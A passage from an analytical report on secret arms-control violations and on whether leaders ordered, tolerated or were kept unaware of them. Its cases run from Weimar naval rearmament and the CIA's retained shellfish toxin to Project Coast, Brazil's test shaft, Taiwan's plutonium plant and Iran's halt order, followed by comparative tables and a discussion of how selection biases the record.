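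### Captain Lohmann's secret funds

The navy had its own program. According to the CIA's *The Lohmann Affair*, a study drawn largely from captured German records, a logistics officer named Captain Walther Lohmann took charge of the navy's "black" funds early in 1923. The funds held at least $25 million from the sale of warships that the Allies had ordered Germany to scrap, and another $2.5 million from money the Reichstag had approved during the French occupation of the Ruhr.

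Lohmann paid three German shipyards to run a submarine design office in the Netherlands, and in 1926 he arranged for a yard in Cadiz, Spain, to build one of its designs. He subsidised the aircraft makers Heinkel, Dornier and Rohrbach. He bought another aircraft company to test "commercial" planes that closely resembled foreign fighters and bombers, and he financed a flying service that trained a dozen young naval officers a year as pilots.

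Gessler and the navy's commander, Admiral Paul Behnke, seem to have let Lohmann spend the money as he liked. Lohmann picked the one inspector who audited the funds, and the inspector had no authority to ask whether a payment was sensible. Lohmann's superiors had agreed to most of the projects at the start, but he began some that even the navy's commander did not know about.

The best documented things he hid from them had little to do with weapons. The funds were running low by 1926, and he hoped to refill them with profits from ordinary business. One of his companies tried to take the British bacon market from the Danes. Another planned to raise sunken ships by surrounding them with ice. He also gave more than $2.5 million to Phoebus, a film company with capital of about $1 million, and told his superiors about only one of the five grants. To get their signatures on a loan guarantee, he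 assured them that another company would bear any loss, although he had already promised that company in writing that it would not have to pay.

A former Phoebus director with a grudge told the story to Kurd Wenkel, a financial journalist. Wenkel checked it and published it in the Berliner Tageblatt on 8 and 9 August 1927. He thought the navy was trying to strengthen the political right and apparently did not know that Lohmann's main job was to pay for illegal weapons.

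Marx's cabinet was anxious to stop anyone else finding out, so it put pressure on the newspaper, and Marx himself spoke to party leaders to make sure they kept quiet. Gessler resigned, as did Admiral Hans Zenker, Behnke's successor. In the Reichstag, only a young Communist, Ernst Schneller, raised the treaty. He said correctly that Lohmann had been involved in building submarines in Spain, but he also claimed that Germany's former enemies were helping to prepare a joint attack on the Soviet Union, and the serious newspapers ignored him. Allied arms inspectors had left Germany at the start of that year. According to the CIA study, policy-makers in London and Paris probably chose to overlook the affair.

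Lohmann got early retirement on a reduced pension. Investigators found that he had not stolen anything, and a court martial might have revealed the treaty violations. Governments generally have trouble punishing people who work on a secret violation, because they can't try them in public without exposing themselves.

In November 1927 the German cabinet created a commission to approve all the armed forces' secret projects. Its members were the heads of the army and navy, the finance minister and the president of the state audit office. The bacon schemes stopped, but the politicians used their new control to expand the illegal work. Spending on it rose from $1.7 million in 1928 to $5.25 million in 1933, the year Hitler took power.

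By contrast, German History in Documents and Images' *The New Minister of the Reichswehr, Wilhelm Groener* describes the choice of Groener, a retired general, to replace Gessler in January 1928 as the end of political control over the army, because he could report directly to President Paul von Hindenburg without going through the cabinet. The cabinet may well have lost influence over the army, but it still knew what the army was doing. In October 1928 the heads of the army and navy described their secret measures to the cabinet of Hermann Müller, a Social Democrat like Scheidemann, and the ministers accepted responsibility for them. Carl Severing, one of those ministers, told the Nuremberg tribunal about the meeting in 1946.

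For much of the 1920s, German governments thus tolerated rearmament that violated the treaty, and some chancellors actively helped. From the end of 1927, the government ordered it. Only part of Lohmann's business was concealed from his leaders, and much of that part was foolish but legal under the treaty.

### The CIA's shellfish toxin

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969. On 14 February 1970 he also renounced toxins, which are poisons produced by living things, and ordered the destruction of all stocks not needed for defensive research. In May 1975 CIA staff searching a little-used storeroom found about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, a nerve poison that can kill within seconds. A CIA official estimated that this was enough to kill at least 14,000 people if swallowed, though swallowing is an inefficient way to deliver it.

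The Church Committee's *Unauthorized Storage of Toxic Agents* (1976), the record of Senate hearings held in September 1975, contains sworn testimony from officials at several levels of the CIA. The agency had worked on poisons since 1952 with a division of Fort Detrick, the army's biological laboratory in Maryland. It wanted suicide devices for its agents and darts that could kill people without their noticing the hit. Only two or three CIA officers at a time were cleared to know about the project.

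Nathan Gordon, a chemist who ran the branch responsible, saw from Nixon's announcements that the project was in danger. On 16 February 1970 he drafted a memorandum for Thomas Karamessines, the head of clandestine operations, to sign and send to the CIA's director, Richard Helms. Gordon noted that the agency's stock at Fort Detrick was missing from the inventory the army was using to plan the destruction. The stock included 100 grams of anthrax and 50 grams of smallpox virus. He suggested moving it to a private company in Baltimore, which would look after it for no more than $75,000 a year.

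Gordon's superior, Sidney Gottlieb, did not forward the memorandum and instead decided to end the project. Gordon told Fort Detrick that it could do what it liked with the CIA's materials. Some days later, by Gordon's account, the army's project officer, Charles Senseney, called to ask whether the CIA wanted to keep its 5 grams of shellfish toxin. Gordon consulted his two colleagues and accepted. They stored the toxin in a freezer and told none of their superiors.

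The army delivered almost 11 grams, more than half of which was its own. Gordon said he learned this only in 1975. The Defense Department had worked hard to show the world that it was complying, and according to Senator Charles Mathias it destroyed its agents once, then repeated the procedure three or four times. But a label found with the toxin was dated 18 February 1970, a day after staff at Fort Detrick had drawn up an inventory that omitted the toxin. Senator Walter Mondale thought this came close to fraud. At least a few people in the army had evidently made the same decision as Gordon.

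Gordon said in his defence that he and his colleagues regarded the toxin as a chemical, and that Nixon's orders concerned military weapons for use in war. In his statement of February 1970, Nixon acknowledged that toxins are chemicals but renounced them whether they came from living organisms or from chemical synthesis. Gordon had obtained a copy of the statement at the time. He also said that nobody had passed on an order to destroy the agency's stocks, and that he would have obeyed one.

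Helms and Karamessines testified that they gave Gottlieb clear oral instructions. Gottlieb, who could have said what he did with them, was not a witness. William Colby, the director in 1975, told the senators that Gordon, the former branch chief, remembered being instructed, after the toxin had arrived, to have Fort Detrick destroy the CIA's materials. By Colby's account, Gordon passed the instruction on but left out the toxin, which was no longer at Fort Detrick. Gordon testified that he visited Fort Detrick before the delivery. If Colby's order of events is right, Gordon carried out the instruction in a way that let him keep the toxin.

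Helms put nothing in writing and did not check that the toxins were gone. When Senator Frank Church, the committee's chairman, asked who had told him they were, he replied, "I read about it in the newspapers." He also said that he did not recall telling the National Security Council's study group, which prepared Nixon's policy, that the CIA had any biological weapons, and that he would not normally have done so. Senior officials therefore designed the ban without knowing about one of the stocks it covered. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, may not have thought much about the matter afterwards. The National Security Archive points out that neither mentions the decision in his memoirs.

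Gordon seems to have gained nothing personally. He said that the toxin had taken years of costly research to produce and might be useful in medicine, though the CIA did no research on it in the five years it was in the freezer. Helms thought Gordon and his colleagues had acted from decent motives, for what they saw as the greater good. Someone who expected officials to disobey only for higher rank or bigger budgets would not have predicted this. Keeping the toxin brought the branch no extra money, but it took almost no effort, and the risk of discovery must have seemed tiny.

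The CIA discovered the toxin because Colby had repeatedly told staff to report any past activity that might now look questionable. In late April 1975, a CIA officer who had not worked directly on the project mentioned the agency's connection with Fort Detrick. Staff looked for records, then searched the laboratory's storage rooms and found the toxin on 20 May. The CIA told the White House at once and the Senate committee in mid-June.

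Church was wrong when he said at the hearings that the CIA had kept the poison for five years after the United States had made an international commitment to give it up. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975. (James Leonard, who had led the American negotiators, told the senators it was the 25th, and Leitenberg gives the 27th.) For almost all of the five years, the CIA was violating a presidential order but not a treaty in force.

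When the search party found the toxin, however, the convention had been binding for eight weeks. It gave parties nine months to destroy their stocks or convert them to peaceful use, so the United States had until late December. The convention also forbids parties to retain such materials without a peaceful purpose, and Leonard testified that keeping toxin in reserve for some other possible use was not legitimate. Gordon had said the CIA's policy was to maintain a "potential capability". By Leonard's test, the breach probably began the day the convention became binding, though the deadline leaves room to argue that the United States never broke the treaty. President Gerald Ford, who had succeeded Nixon the previous August, would not have known about the toxin.

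Gordon defied an order, since Nixon had announced the ban to the world and Gordon had read it. His defiance was also concealed from Nixon, and apparently from everyone between Nixon and Gordon's branch. Leonard did not expect the case to make other governments refuse future agreements, because they would see that American leaders had not intended to cheat. But he thought they would be less willing to accept American assurances in place of detailed enforcement rules. He suggested sending an unclassified written order to the people who handle the material, each of whom would certify that he had read it and that his office complied. He had heard that the Defense Department did something like this for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

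### Telling Moscow that the program continued

Starting in 1965, the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research to mislead Soviet scientists, according to Leitenberg. After Nixon's announcement in November 1969, at about the time Gordon was hiding the stock, they used a double agent to tell Moscow falsely that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive biological program.

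The National Security Council and the CIA knew nothing about these messages until early 1971. An official who had heard about the operation at an FBI briefing alerted the council, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. Kissinger chaired a committee that was supposed to approve covert operations, but it did not oversee all of the FBI's work.

The deception broke no treaty, because the Biological Weapons Convention did not yet exist and, in any case, bans weapons rather than false claims to have them. But the FBI and the army were undermining a policy that Nixon had announced as an example to other countries. Their story also happened to be true in one small respect, because American officials had kept a secret stock after the ban. There is no sign that the people telling the story knew about this stock in Gordon's freezer.

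Historians disagree about whether the deception did any harm. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asked whether American intelligence had been too clever. Dmitri Polyakov was a Soviet military intelligence officer who secretly worked for the Americans and helped pass on the false reports. According to Ramsay's *Cold War Stories*, Garthoff also told a conference that a related operation may have spurred the Soviets to produce deadlier chemical and biological agents. In that operation, Cassidy, an American army sergeant, pretended to spy for Moscow for about two decades.

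Leitenberg calls the biological deception "incomprehensibly foolish" but concludes that it did not influence the Soviet decision to violate the convention. He interviewed officials and senior scientists, and found no mention of the deception in Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992. Its absence from those papers is weak evidence, since the decision dates from 1971. The interviews are stronger evidence, although few of the people who made the decision were still alive. General Smirnov may have believed independently of the FBI that the Americans had only pretended to stop. Still, the messages ended only months before the Central Committee approved the program's expansion, and it isn't clear that anyone ever told Moscow they had been false.

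### The biodefence projects of 2001

On 4 September 2001 the New York Times revealed three secret American projects, which its reporters Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad also described in their book *Germs*. In Clear Vision, which ran from 1997 to 2000, the CIA had a contractor build and test copies of a Soviet bomblet for spreading germs. The copies had no fuse and no live agent. A Pentagon agency built the $1.6 million germ plant that Koblentz cites, which produced only harmless microbes. The Defense Intelligence Agency was also planning to make a genetically modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described, to test whether the American vaccine worked against it.

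The convention treats germs and equipment differently. Article I allows a country to hold germs and toxins in types and quantities it can justify for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A small amount of modified anthrax for testing a vaccine fits this fairly easily. The same article bans weapons and delivery equipment designed to spread germs or toxins for hostile purposes or in war, and it makes no exception for defence.

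Critics therefore argued that the bomblet was illegal whatever the CIA wanted it for. Defenders replied that the CIA had designed its copy to measure a threat and not to attack anyone. The critics seem to have the better of the argument about the text, because a copy of a weapon shares the weapon's design. The defenders have a reasonable point about its purpose, and a bomblet with no fuse or germs was no use to an army. But the United States would almost certainly have accused Russia of a violation if it had found Russians secretly testing one. (The Soviet bomblet itself may have had American ancestors. Leitenberg says that the Pentagon carelessly published details of its own germ bomblets in the 1960s and 1970s, and that the Soviet Union apparently copied them.)

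Government lawyers had disagreed about Clear Vision before it became public, so the CIA had not hidden it from everyone outside the agency. Officials from President Bill Clinton's White House later said they had not known about all of the work. Their ignorance is more worrying because some of them were responsible for policy on the convention. But telling only part of the White House is very different from deceiving the president, and no public document establishes what Clinton himself knew.

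The agencies had not defied anybody either. President George W. Bush's administration said that all three projects were lawful, and the Pentagon said it planned to go ahead with the anthrax strain. If Clear Vision was a breach, it was probably tolerated under Clinton while some of the responsible officials did not know about it. Bush's officials defended it after the tests had ended.

The United States had left the projects out of the voluntary declarations that parties to the convention exchange each year. A few weeks before the newspaper's report, it had rejected the draft protocol that would have required fuller declarations of biodefence work. The National Security Archive notes that the reporters' findings reached a wide public a week before the 11 September attacks. Letters containing anthrax killed five Americans that autumn, and few politicians wanted to argue that their country was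 doing too much research on germ weapons.

### Project Coast

South Africa is only partly an example of an elected government. In the 1980s white citizens elected the legislators who held power, Coloured and Indian citizens had weaker chambers from 1984, and the black majority could not vote in national elections. The country had belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention since 1975, but in 1981 its armed forces began a secret chemical and biological program called Project Coast and chose Wouter Basson, an army doctor of about 30, to run it.

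Basson worked through companies that looked private. Scientists at one of them, Roodeplaat Research Laboratories, later testified that they had grown anthrax and other pathogens and put poisons into cigarettes, chocolates and drinks. These weapons were for murdering individuals rather than for fighting wars, but the convention has no exception for small quantities intended for hostile use.

A committee of senior officers, including the chief of the armed forces and the surgeon general, nominally supervised Basson. South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated the crimes of the apartheid era and held hearings on the program in 1998, concluded that the committee depended on him to understand the work. Niel Knobel, the surgeon general and Basson's direct superior, admitted that he did not understand the technical side. Basson also arranged much of the foreign purchasing,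 so the officers who approved his budgets relied on him to explain what the money had bought.

The officers' ignorance was convenient for them, and some of it may have been deliberate. The army set up front companies and paid for them for more than ten years, so it had at least decided not to look closely. The program began under President P. W. Botha, and his defence minister and the military leadership authorised it in outline. Authorisation for the murder weapons, such as poisoned chocolates, is harder to trace, because a general could have approved a budget without seeing a list of them.

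F. W. de Klerk succeeded Botha in 1989, and Knobel briefed him on the program early in 1990. The officers later said that de Klerk told them not to produce lethal chemical agents but let work on incapacitating ones continue. They had good reason to say that they had informed the president and followed his orders. Their accounts suggest that de Klerk knew a chemical program existed and had been given a mild description of it. There is much less evidence that anyone told him about Roodeplaat's poisons.

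De Klerk learned more in December 1992, when General Pierre Steyn, an air force officer, reported to him on the military's covert units. De Klerk had asked Steyn to investigate them after a judicial commission raided a military intelligence office that November. He promptly suspended or retired 23 officers, and Basson was among those who had to leave. Yeltsin had promised to do the same but did not. De Klerk had already had the country's nuclear weapons dismantled, so he was clearly able to close a weapons program he knew about.

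Closing the program still depended on Basson. In January 1993 he took charge of dumping its chemicals and drugs at sea, with no independent inspector present. In April 1994, days before South Africa's first election open to all races, American and British diplomats told de Klerk that they were worried about what remained and who might get it. Nelson Mandela's new government rehired Basson as a military doctor in 1995, partly because the American and British governments feared that he would sell his knowledge to Libya.

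Police arrested Basson in January 1997 on suspicion of selling ecstasy and found trunks of program documents that he should not have had. The commission used them at its hearings the next year. A court acquitted him of all charges in 2002, so the scientists' statements about particular murder plots never led to a conviction. Project Coast violated the treaty on Botha's orders, at least in outline. The violation was then concealed from de Klerk until late 1992, if the mild briefing of 1990 was all he received.

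### Insiders, journalists and auditors

| Case | Kind of violation | What exposed it | What leaders did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| German bases in Russia | Tolerated, with help from some chancellors | Press, then a speech in parliament | Let the work continue |
| Lohmann's funds | Mostly tolerated, partly concealed | A former film company director, then the press | Hid the treaty breach and expanded the work |
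| CIA toxin | Defied order, concealed | An insider, after the director asked staff to come forward | Told the Senate and offered to give up the toxin |
| FBI and army deception | No breach, but contrary to the president's policy | An official at a briefing | Stopped it |
| Clear Vision | Disputed; tolerated if a breach | Press | Defended it |
| Project Coast | Ordered, then concealed in important parts | A military inquiry, then a drug arrest | Dismissed officers, with little checking of stocks |

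Insiders contributed to nearly all these discoveries, and the press mostly published what insiders said. Auditors did badly at detecting violations. Lohmann's inspector had no power to object, and nothing in the Senate testimony suggests that anyone audited the CIA's storeroom, which Gordon had never inventoried. Parliaments usually learned of a violation after somebody else had found it. However, the CIA's insider came forward when Congress was already investigating the agency and staff had more reason than usual to confess.

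None of these countries' elections or parliaments prevented the work from starting. This is limited evidence that democracy fails to deter such work, because an official who decides against keeping a banned stock for fear that a journalist might find out leaves no record. Nor does anyone know how many secret stocks remain undiscovered. The cases are better evidence about what happens after exposure, which depended mostly on whether the leaders had wanted the work to stop. The CIA gave up its toxin within months. Marx's cabinet instead drew lessons from a newspaper scandal about how to run an illegal arms program more efficiently.

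## When have leaders succeeded in closing such programs, and how common is failure?

Taiwan gave up a hidden plutonium plant in 1988. In 1990, Brazil's president closed a secret military nuclear test site and South Africa's president began scrapping six atomic bombs. None of these closures is a clear example of a leader making his own agency obey a treaty, because Brazil and South Africa had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty when they did the work, and Taiwan, which had ratified it, stopped before finishing the plant. But like Yeltsin, these leaders had to get secretive organisations to destroy things that hardly anyone else understood.

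### Brazil's test shaft

The Brazilian air force began surveying the Cachimbo hills, in a remote part of the Amazon, in 1981. By July 1986 it had dug a shaft 320 metres deep and one metre wide. Folha's *Serra Do Cachimbo May Be Nuclear Test Site* (1986) described the site that August and gave 1991 as the year it was expected to be ready, but noted that the pits could also store nuclear waste.

José Sarney said on television in 2005 that he had learned in 1986, while president of Brazil, that the military wanted to test a bomb. He said he "immediately ordered the hole to be refilled" and stopped all work on weapons, but kept the matter secret to avoid offending Argentina. MercoPress (2005) concludes that the armed forces disobeyed him, and a shaft at Cachimbo was certainly open in 1990.

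That may be right, but Sarney had an interest in being remembered as the president who said no. Arms Control Wonk (2014) reports that the military had asked him to support the project, so the generals were probably not hiding it from him. If he did give the order, he gave it in secret and apparently never checked whether it was followed, which made it easy to ignore.

Fernando Collor, Brazil's first popularly elected president in 29 years, took office in March 1990. The military had asked for his support soon after the election, and he had refused. That September he flew photographers to the air base at Cachimbo and threw two shovelfuls of lime into the shaft. Arms Control Wonk reports that the heads of the three armed services looked on. A week later he told the United Nations that Brazil rejected all nuclear tests, even for peaceful purposes. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2004),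 he was the first Brazilian president to renounce "peaceful" explosions.

The closing ceremony put only two shovels of lime into a 320-metre shaft. It probably mattered because the service chiefs were photographed there, so anyone who restarted the project would be defying a decision the whole country had seen. Collor also closed less of the program than he appeared to. Brazil kept its enrichment technology and promised to make only low-enriched uranium. Its plants could have enriched uranium for bombs, although there is no sign that they did.

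The project broke no treaty in force for Brazil, which joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1998. But it conflicted with Brazil's 1988 constitution, which allows nuclear activity only for peaceful purposes. If Sarney's story is true, the military resisted him for four years and then gave way to Collor within months.

### South Africa's six bombs

South African prime ministers had wanted the bombs, so de Klerk was not dealing with a rogue agency. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* gives two dates for the original decision to build them. De Klerk and the IAEA's inspectors put it in 1974, while the head of the state Atomic Energy Corporation put it in 1977.

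In late 1989 de Klerk's government ordered the closure of the plant that enriched uranium for South Africa's nuclear bombs, according to the FW de Klerk Foundation's *On the 30th anniversary of decision to dismantle nuclear programme*. On 26 February 1990 de Klerk signed *Dismantling of Nuclear Weapons* (Republic of South Africa, 1990), which authorized work to begin on taking the bombs apart. Armscor, the state arms company that held the bombs, recast the uranium and returned it to the Atomic Energy Corporation. Workers then removed walls and broke up the concrete floor of the building where Armscor had processed the uranium.

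South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July 1991. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, Armscor had not handed over all the uranium by then, but did so before the country's inspection agreement came into force on 16 September. The first IAEA team arrived in November. Closing the program had taken about a year and a half, and there is no sign that Armscor or the army resisted.

This obedience came with little openness. An Armscor official said they wanted the building clean enough to deny that the program had ever existed. The government hoped never to admit to the program, according to South African History Online, and de Klerk told parliament about it only on 24 March 1993, under growing foreign scrutiny. Armscor kept the bombs' main non-nuclear parts and detailed drawings, and did not start destroying many of them until 1992. By then South Africa belonged to a treaty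 that forbids it to make or acquire bombs. The treaty doesn't mention old drawings, so keeping them was probably not a breach.

De Klerk had much more trouble closing Project Coast in the same few years, partly because he knew far less about it than about the nuclear weapons program. The nuclear program was also easier to close because uranium can be weighed. Armscor had to hand its uranium to a different organisation, and foreign inspectors could later compare the amount with production records. Nobody could check Basson's dumping at sea in that way.

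Even this closure left some expertise for sale, and A.Q. Khan's network later bought it for Libya.

### Taiwan after Chang Hsien-yi's defection

Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, a senior engineer in Taiwan's secret nuclear program, was a CIA informant. Cheung's *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons* dates the program to the 1960s, when Taipei wanted to keep pace with China. By the 1980s, according to the National Security Archive, Taiwan wanted to be able to build a bomb within a few months but had no specific intention of building one.

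In January 1988 American officials got Chang out of the country because they feared his information was detailed enough for Taiwanese intelligence to identify him as its source. President Chiang Ching-kuo died the same month, leaving his successor, Lee Teng-hui, to deal with Washington. By 24 March Taiwan had stopped building a secret plutonium separation plant and had shut down the reactor that could have supplied it, the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported. The United States and the IAEA then worked to have the weapons facilities dismantled, according to the Taipei Times (2017).

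The agency resisted for about two months at most, but it had been stopped before. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* describes earlier American restrictions, including an effort to ship the reactor's used fuel to the United States. American scientists also worked with Taiwanese scientists on permitted projects, partly to monitor them. Taiwan still tried again, and the United States found out through a spy in the program.

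It is unclear whether Taiwan's presidents had lost control of the work or approved of it. Chang later said that he had feared ambitious politicians, including military "strongmen", but his fears do not show what Chiang had ordered. An earlier president, Chiang Kai-shek, heard objections from his science adviser, the physicist Wu Ta-you, who opposed a 1967 Defence Ministry plan to produce plutonium for weapons. The Institute credits Wu with helping to stop the plan.

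The plant would have broken Taiwan's commitments to the United States. It is harder to say whether Taiwan had already violated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because it never finished the plant and the treaty bans making a bomb more clearly than it bans developing the ability to make one.

### Iran's halt order of 2003

Iran did belong to the treaty, and it had a structured weapons project, the AMAD Plan. In late 2003 senior officials issued a "halt order" that stopped the project "rather abruptly", in the words of a 2011 IAEA report quoted in the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities*. Over the next few months Iran stripped a former headquarters at Lavisan-Shian. Scientists there had worked on a device that releases neutrons to start a bomb's chain reaction, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive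 Iran NPT Safeguards Report*.

The experts stayed together, most recently at SPND, a research body under the Defence Ministry. In a 2012 cable quoted in Business Insider's *Iran's weaponization work went on for 6 years longer than believed*, Israeli intelligence concluded that the scientists had formed SPND to preserve their skills and "joint organizational framework". It also concluded that Iran had not decided to build a bomb.

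Western governments disagreed about how much of Iran's nuclear weapons program had stopped. American intelligence stated with high confidence in 2007 that Iran had halted it. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Breaking Up and Reorienting Iran's Nuclear Weapons Program*, Britain, France, Germany and Israel thought a smaller effort continued. In 2015 the IAEA reported that some work had continued after 2004 but that it had found no sign of any after 2009. The Institute says documents from a captured Iranian archive prove the Europeans and Israelis right. Part of the disagreement seems to be about what counts as a program, since AMAD could have ended while some of its research continued.

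The archive suggests that Iran's work continued with more planning from above than the scientists' own initiative, or an organisation's wish to save its staff and skills, would explain. That makes the case less like Russia after Yeltsin's decree. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2018), officials judged each activity by whether Iran could explain it as peaceful and how quickly they could move it. The Defence Ministry housed the successor body for years, so Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader, could easily have learned its purpose.

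*From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons* (Zimmt, 2026) describes Khamenei's belief that the ability to build a bomb would deter attack without the drawbacks of building one. This strategy is usually called hedging, and *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (Brewer, 2026) treats Iran as an example. The military's interest in nuclear weapons was older. In 1987 Mohsen Rezaei, the commander of the Revolutionary Guards, listed them among the things Iran would need to win its war with Iraq. In October 2024 Kamal Kharrazi, who headed a state foreign policy council, said that only Khamenei's position stopped Iran from making a nuclear weapon.

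Zimmt estimated that by June 2025 Iran could have enriched uranium to weapons grade within two weeks and was a few months from a first bomb. It had not built one in more than twenty years. This is fairly good evidence that the weapons scientists obeyed the main part of the order, though they had little choice, since another organisation held the uranium and the IAEA was inspecting it. Khamenei most likely stopped the bomb project and approved, or at least tolerated, keeping together the people who could restart it. If he had ordered them to disperse and they had ignored him, that would suggest the institution kept the program alive against his wishes, but no such order has come to light.

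### Iran without Khamenei

In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, told the Senate that Khamenei had not reauthorised the nuclear weapons program he suspended in 2003, as quoted in *US Intelligence Says Iran Is 'Not Building a Nuclear Weapon'*. Fox News reported that she also said more open talk about nuclear weapons was probably emboldening their supporters inside Iran's government. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that June. On 28 February 2026 they attacked again and killed Khamenei.

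Accounts conflict on what Iran did between the two attacks. Gabbard wrote in March 2026 that it had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capacity, according to AFP's *Iran was not rebuilding nuclear enrichment, US intelligence finds* (2026). Her own office, ODNI (2026), wrote in its annual assessment that Iran had intended to try to recover. Zimmt says that Iran worked to restore some of its capacity at Fordow and at a tunnel complex called Pickaxe Mountain. These accounts may be less contradictory than they sound, because Iran could have dug tunnels without running centrifuges.

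Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him, but nobody has independently verified a photograph or recording of him since the strike. *Iran's ayatollah pushes the nuclear limits* (Isfahani, 2026), an opinion article, argues that the Revolutionary Guards were in effect running the country when Iran fired two missiles toward the base at Diego Garcia on 20 March. The base is about 4,000 km away, twice the range limit that the elder Khamenei had set. Isfahani attributes the launch to commanders acting for an absent leader. That is plausible, but the launch was one wartime decision about missiles, which no treaty covered, and nobody outside Tehran knows who approved it.

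Not everyone in the Guards wants a bomb. In November 2025 Mohammad-Reza Naqdi, a senior adviser to their commander, published an article arguing that Iran did not need one. Two months earlier, 71 members of parliament had called for one. In August 2026 Zimmt thought the debate was still unresolved. Sharifi reported in October, in *Influential Iranian Officials Openly Call For A Nuclear Bomb*, that Khamenei's death had weakened the taboo.

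The IAEA has been unable to check Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent since June 2025, and it does not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). On 16 November a deputy foreign minister said that inspectors would stay out of the bombed sites until the war had permanently ended. Three days later, at an IAEA meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Tehran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* (Stephen N R) found no verified evidence that Iran had used the gap in inspections to move toward a weapon. If some of the uranium went missing now, outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether a leader had ordered it.

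### Iraq and Syria

Iraq is a much simpler case because Saddam Hussein clearly knew about the violations. Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s, although it had accepted the 1925 ban on their use, and it ran a secret uranium enrichment program while it was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Saddam's son-in-law oversaw the weapons industry, and American forces later captured recordings of Saddam discussing chemical weapons with his aides.

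Iraq also shows that a real closure can fail to convince anybody. In 1991 it secretly destroyed much of what it had left, without inspectors present and with poor records, so it could not prove the destruction afterward. The Iranian newspaper Shargh, which Zimmt quotes, has used Iraq's later ambiguity and the 2003 American invasion as a warning to Tehran. South Africa also hid its dismantlement, but it still had the uranium, which inspectors could measure.

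Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. Bashar al-Assad's air force kept using sarin and chlorine. In 2020 OPCW investigators concluded that such attacks would have required orders from the high command. They did not produce an order signed by Assad, but the attacks continued for years and he punished nobody for them.

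### All the cases together

| Case | Treaty breach? | What the leader knew | Order given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German rearmament, 1920s | Yes | Most of it | Expansion, from 1927 | Work grew |
| Soviet biological weapons, Brezhnev | Yes, from 1975 | The essentials | Expansion | Program grew |
| Soviet biological weapons, Gorbachev | Yes | Probably the outline from 1986 | Destroy stockpiles, keep research | Destruction late, research continued |
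| Russian biological weapons, Yeltsin | Yes | That the program existed | Stop, April 1992 | Military laboratories stayed closed |
| Krasnoyarsk radar, Gorbachev | Yes | Could have learned by end of 1986 | Halt construction, 1987 | Admitted and given up, 1989 |
| Soviet divisions moved to the navy | Yes, said all other signatories | Uncertain at first, then fully | Find a solution, May 1991 | Settled within weeks |
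| Novichok | Treaty not yet in force | Uncertain until September 1992 | None known | Whistleblower prosecuted |
| South Korean laser enrichment | Yes, undeclared | Probably nothing | None | Reported to the IAEA |
| Khan's sales to Iran | By the buyer | Disputed | Nothing important, by Zia's aides' account | Delivered |
| Khan's sales to North Korea | By the buyer | Probably knew | Possibly a barter | Delivered |
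| Khan's sales to Libya | By the buyer | Probably little | None known | Foreign governments stopped them |
| CIA shellfish toxin | Arguably, in 1975 | Nothing | Destroy, 1970 | Kept for five years |
| FBI and army deception | No | Apparently nothing | Stop, 1971 | Stopped |
| Clear Vision bomblet | Disputed | Unclear under Clinton | None to stop | Bush's officials defended it |
| Project Coast | Yes | Outline under Botha, less under de Klerk | Build, then restrict | Closed, stocks poorly checked |
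| Brazilian test shaft | No | Sarney and Collor both knew | Stop, 1986 (by Sarney's account) and 1990 | Obeyed the second time |
| South African bombs | No | Everything important | Dismantle, 1990 | Done in about 19 months |
| Taiwanese plutonium plant | Arguable | Uncertain | Stop, under American pressure | Stopped in about two months |
| Iran after 2003 | Yes | Probably the essentials | Halt | Bomb project stopped, experts kept |
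| Iraq, Saddam Hussein | Yes | Everything important | Build and use | War and inspections ended it |
| Syria, Assad | Yes | Almost certainly knew | Use, almost certainly | Use continued after 2013 |

Counting the cases listed here would be a very poor measure of how often agencies defy their leaders. Nobody can list a program that is still secret, and people write about the exposed ones partly because they are strange. A storeroom of forgotten poison gas gets Senate hearings, but compliance, such as a colonel destroying his stocks when ordered to, gets no attention.

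These two kinds of selection can pull in opposite directions. Suppose that leaders ordered 80 out of 100 secret violations and agencies hid the other 20 from them. If outsiders exposed half of the ordered ones but only a tenth of the hidden ones, they would know of 40 and 2, and would put the agencies' share at about 5 percent. If historians then wrote up both of the hidden cases but only 4 of the ordered ones, their readers would put it at a third. The true share was a fifth. (All these numbers are made up, and nobody knows the real ones.)

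Coding what leaders knew is no easier. A coder who required strong evidence that an agency had hidden or defied something might count only the CIA toxin and the FBI's deception, and the deception broke no treaty, while one who accepted probable or partial concealment could count about a dozen of the 21 rows. The count also depends on what is treated as one case. The United States destroyed its biological arsenal on Nixon's orders, except for a few leftovers, so the same decision could be coded as a great success or as a defied order.

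### What separates the closures from the failures

Leaders were most successful when they ordered a specific physical step that someone outside the agency could verify. De Klerk had one organisation hand its uranium to another, and Taiwan shut down a reactor while the Americans watched. Yeltsin, however, had to rely on his generals' assurances, and Sarney, if he gave the order at all, seems to have made much the same mistake.

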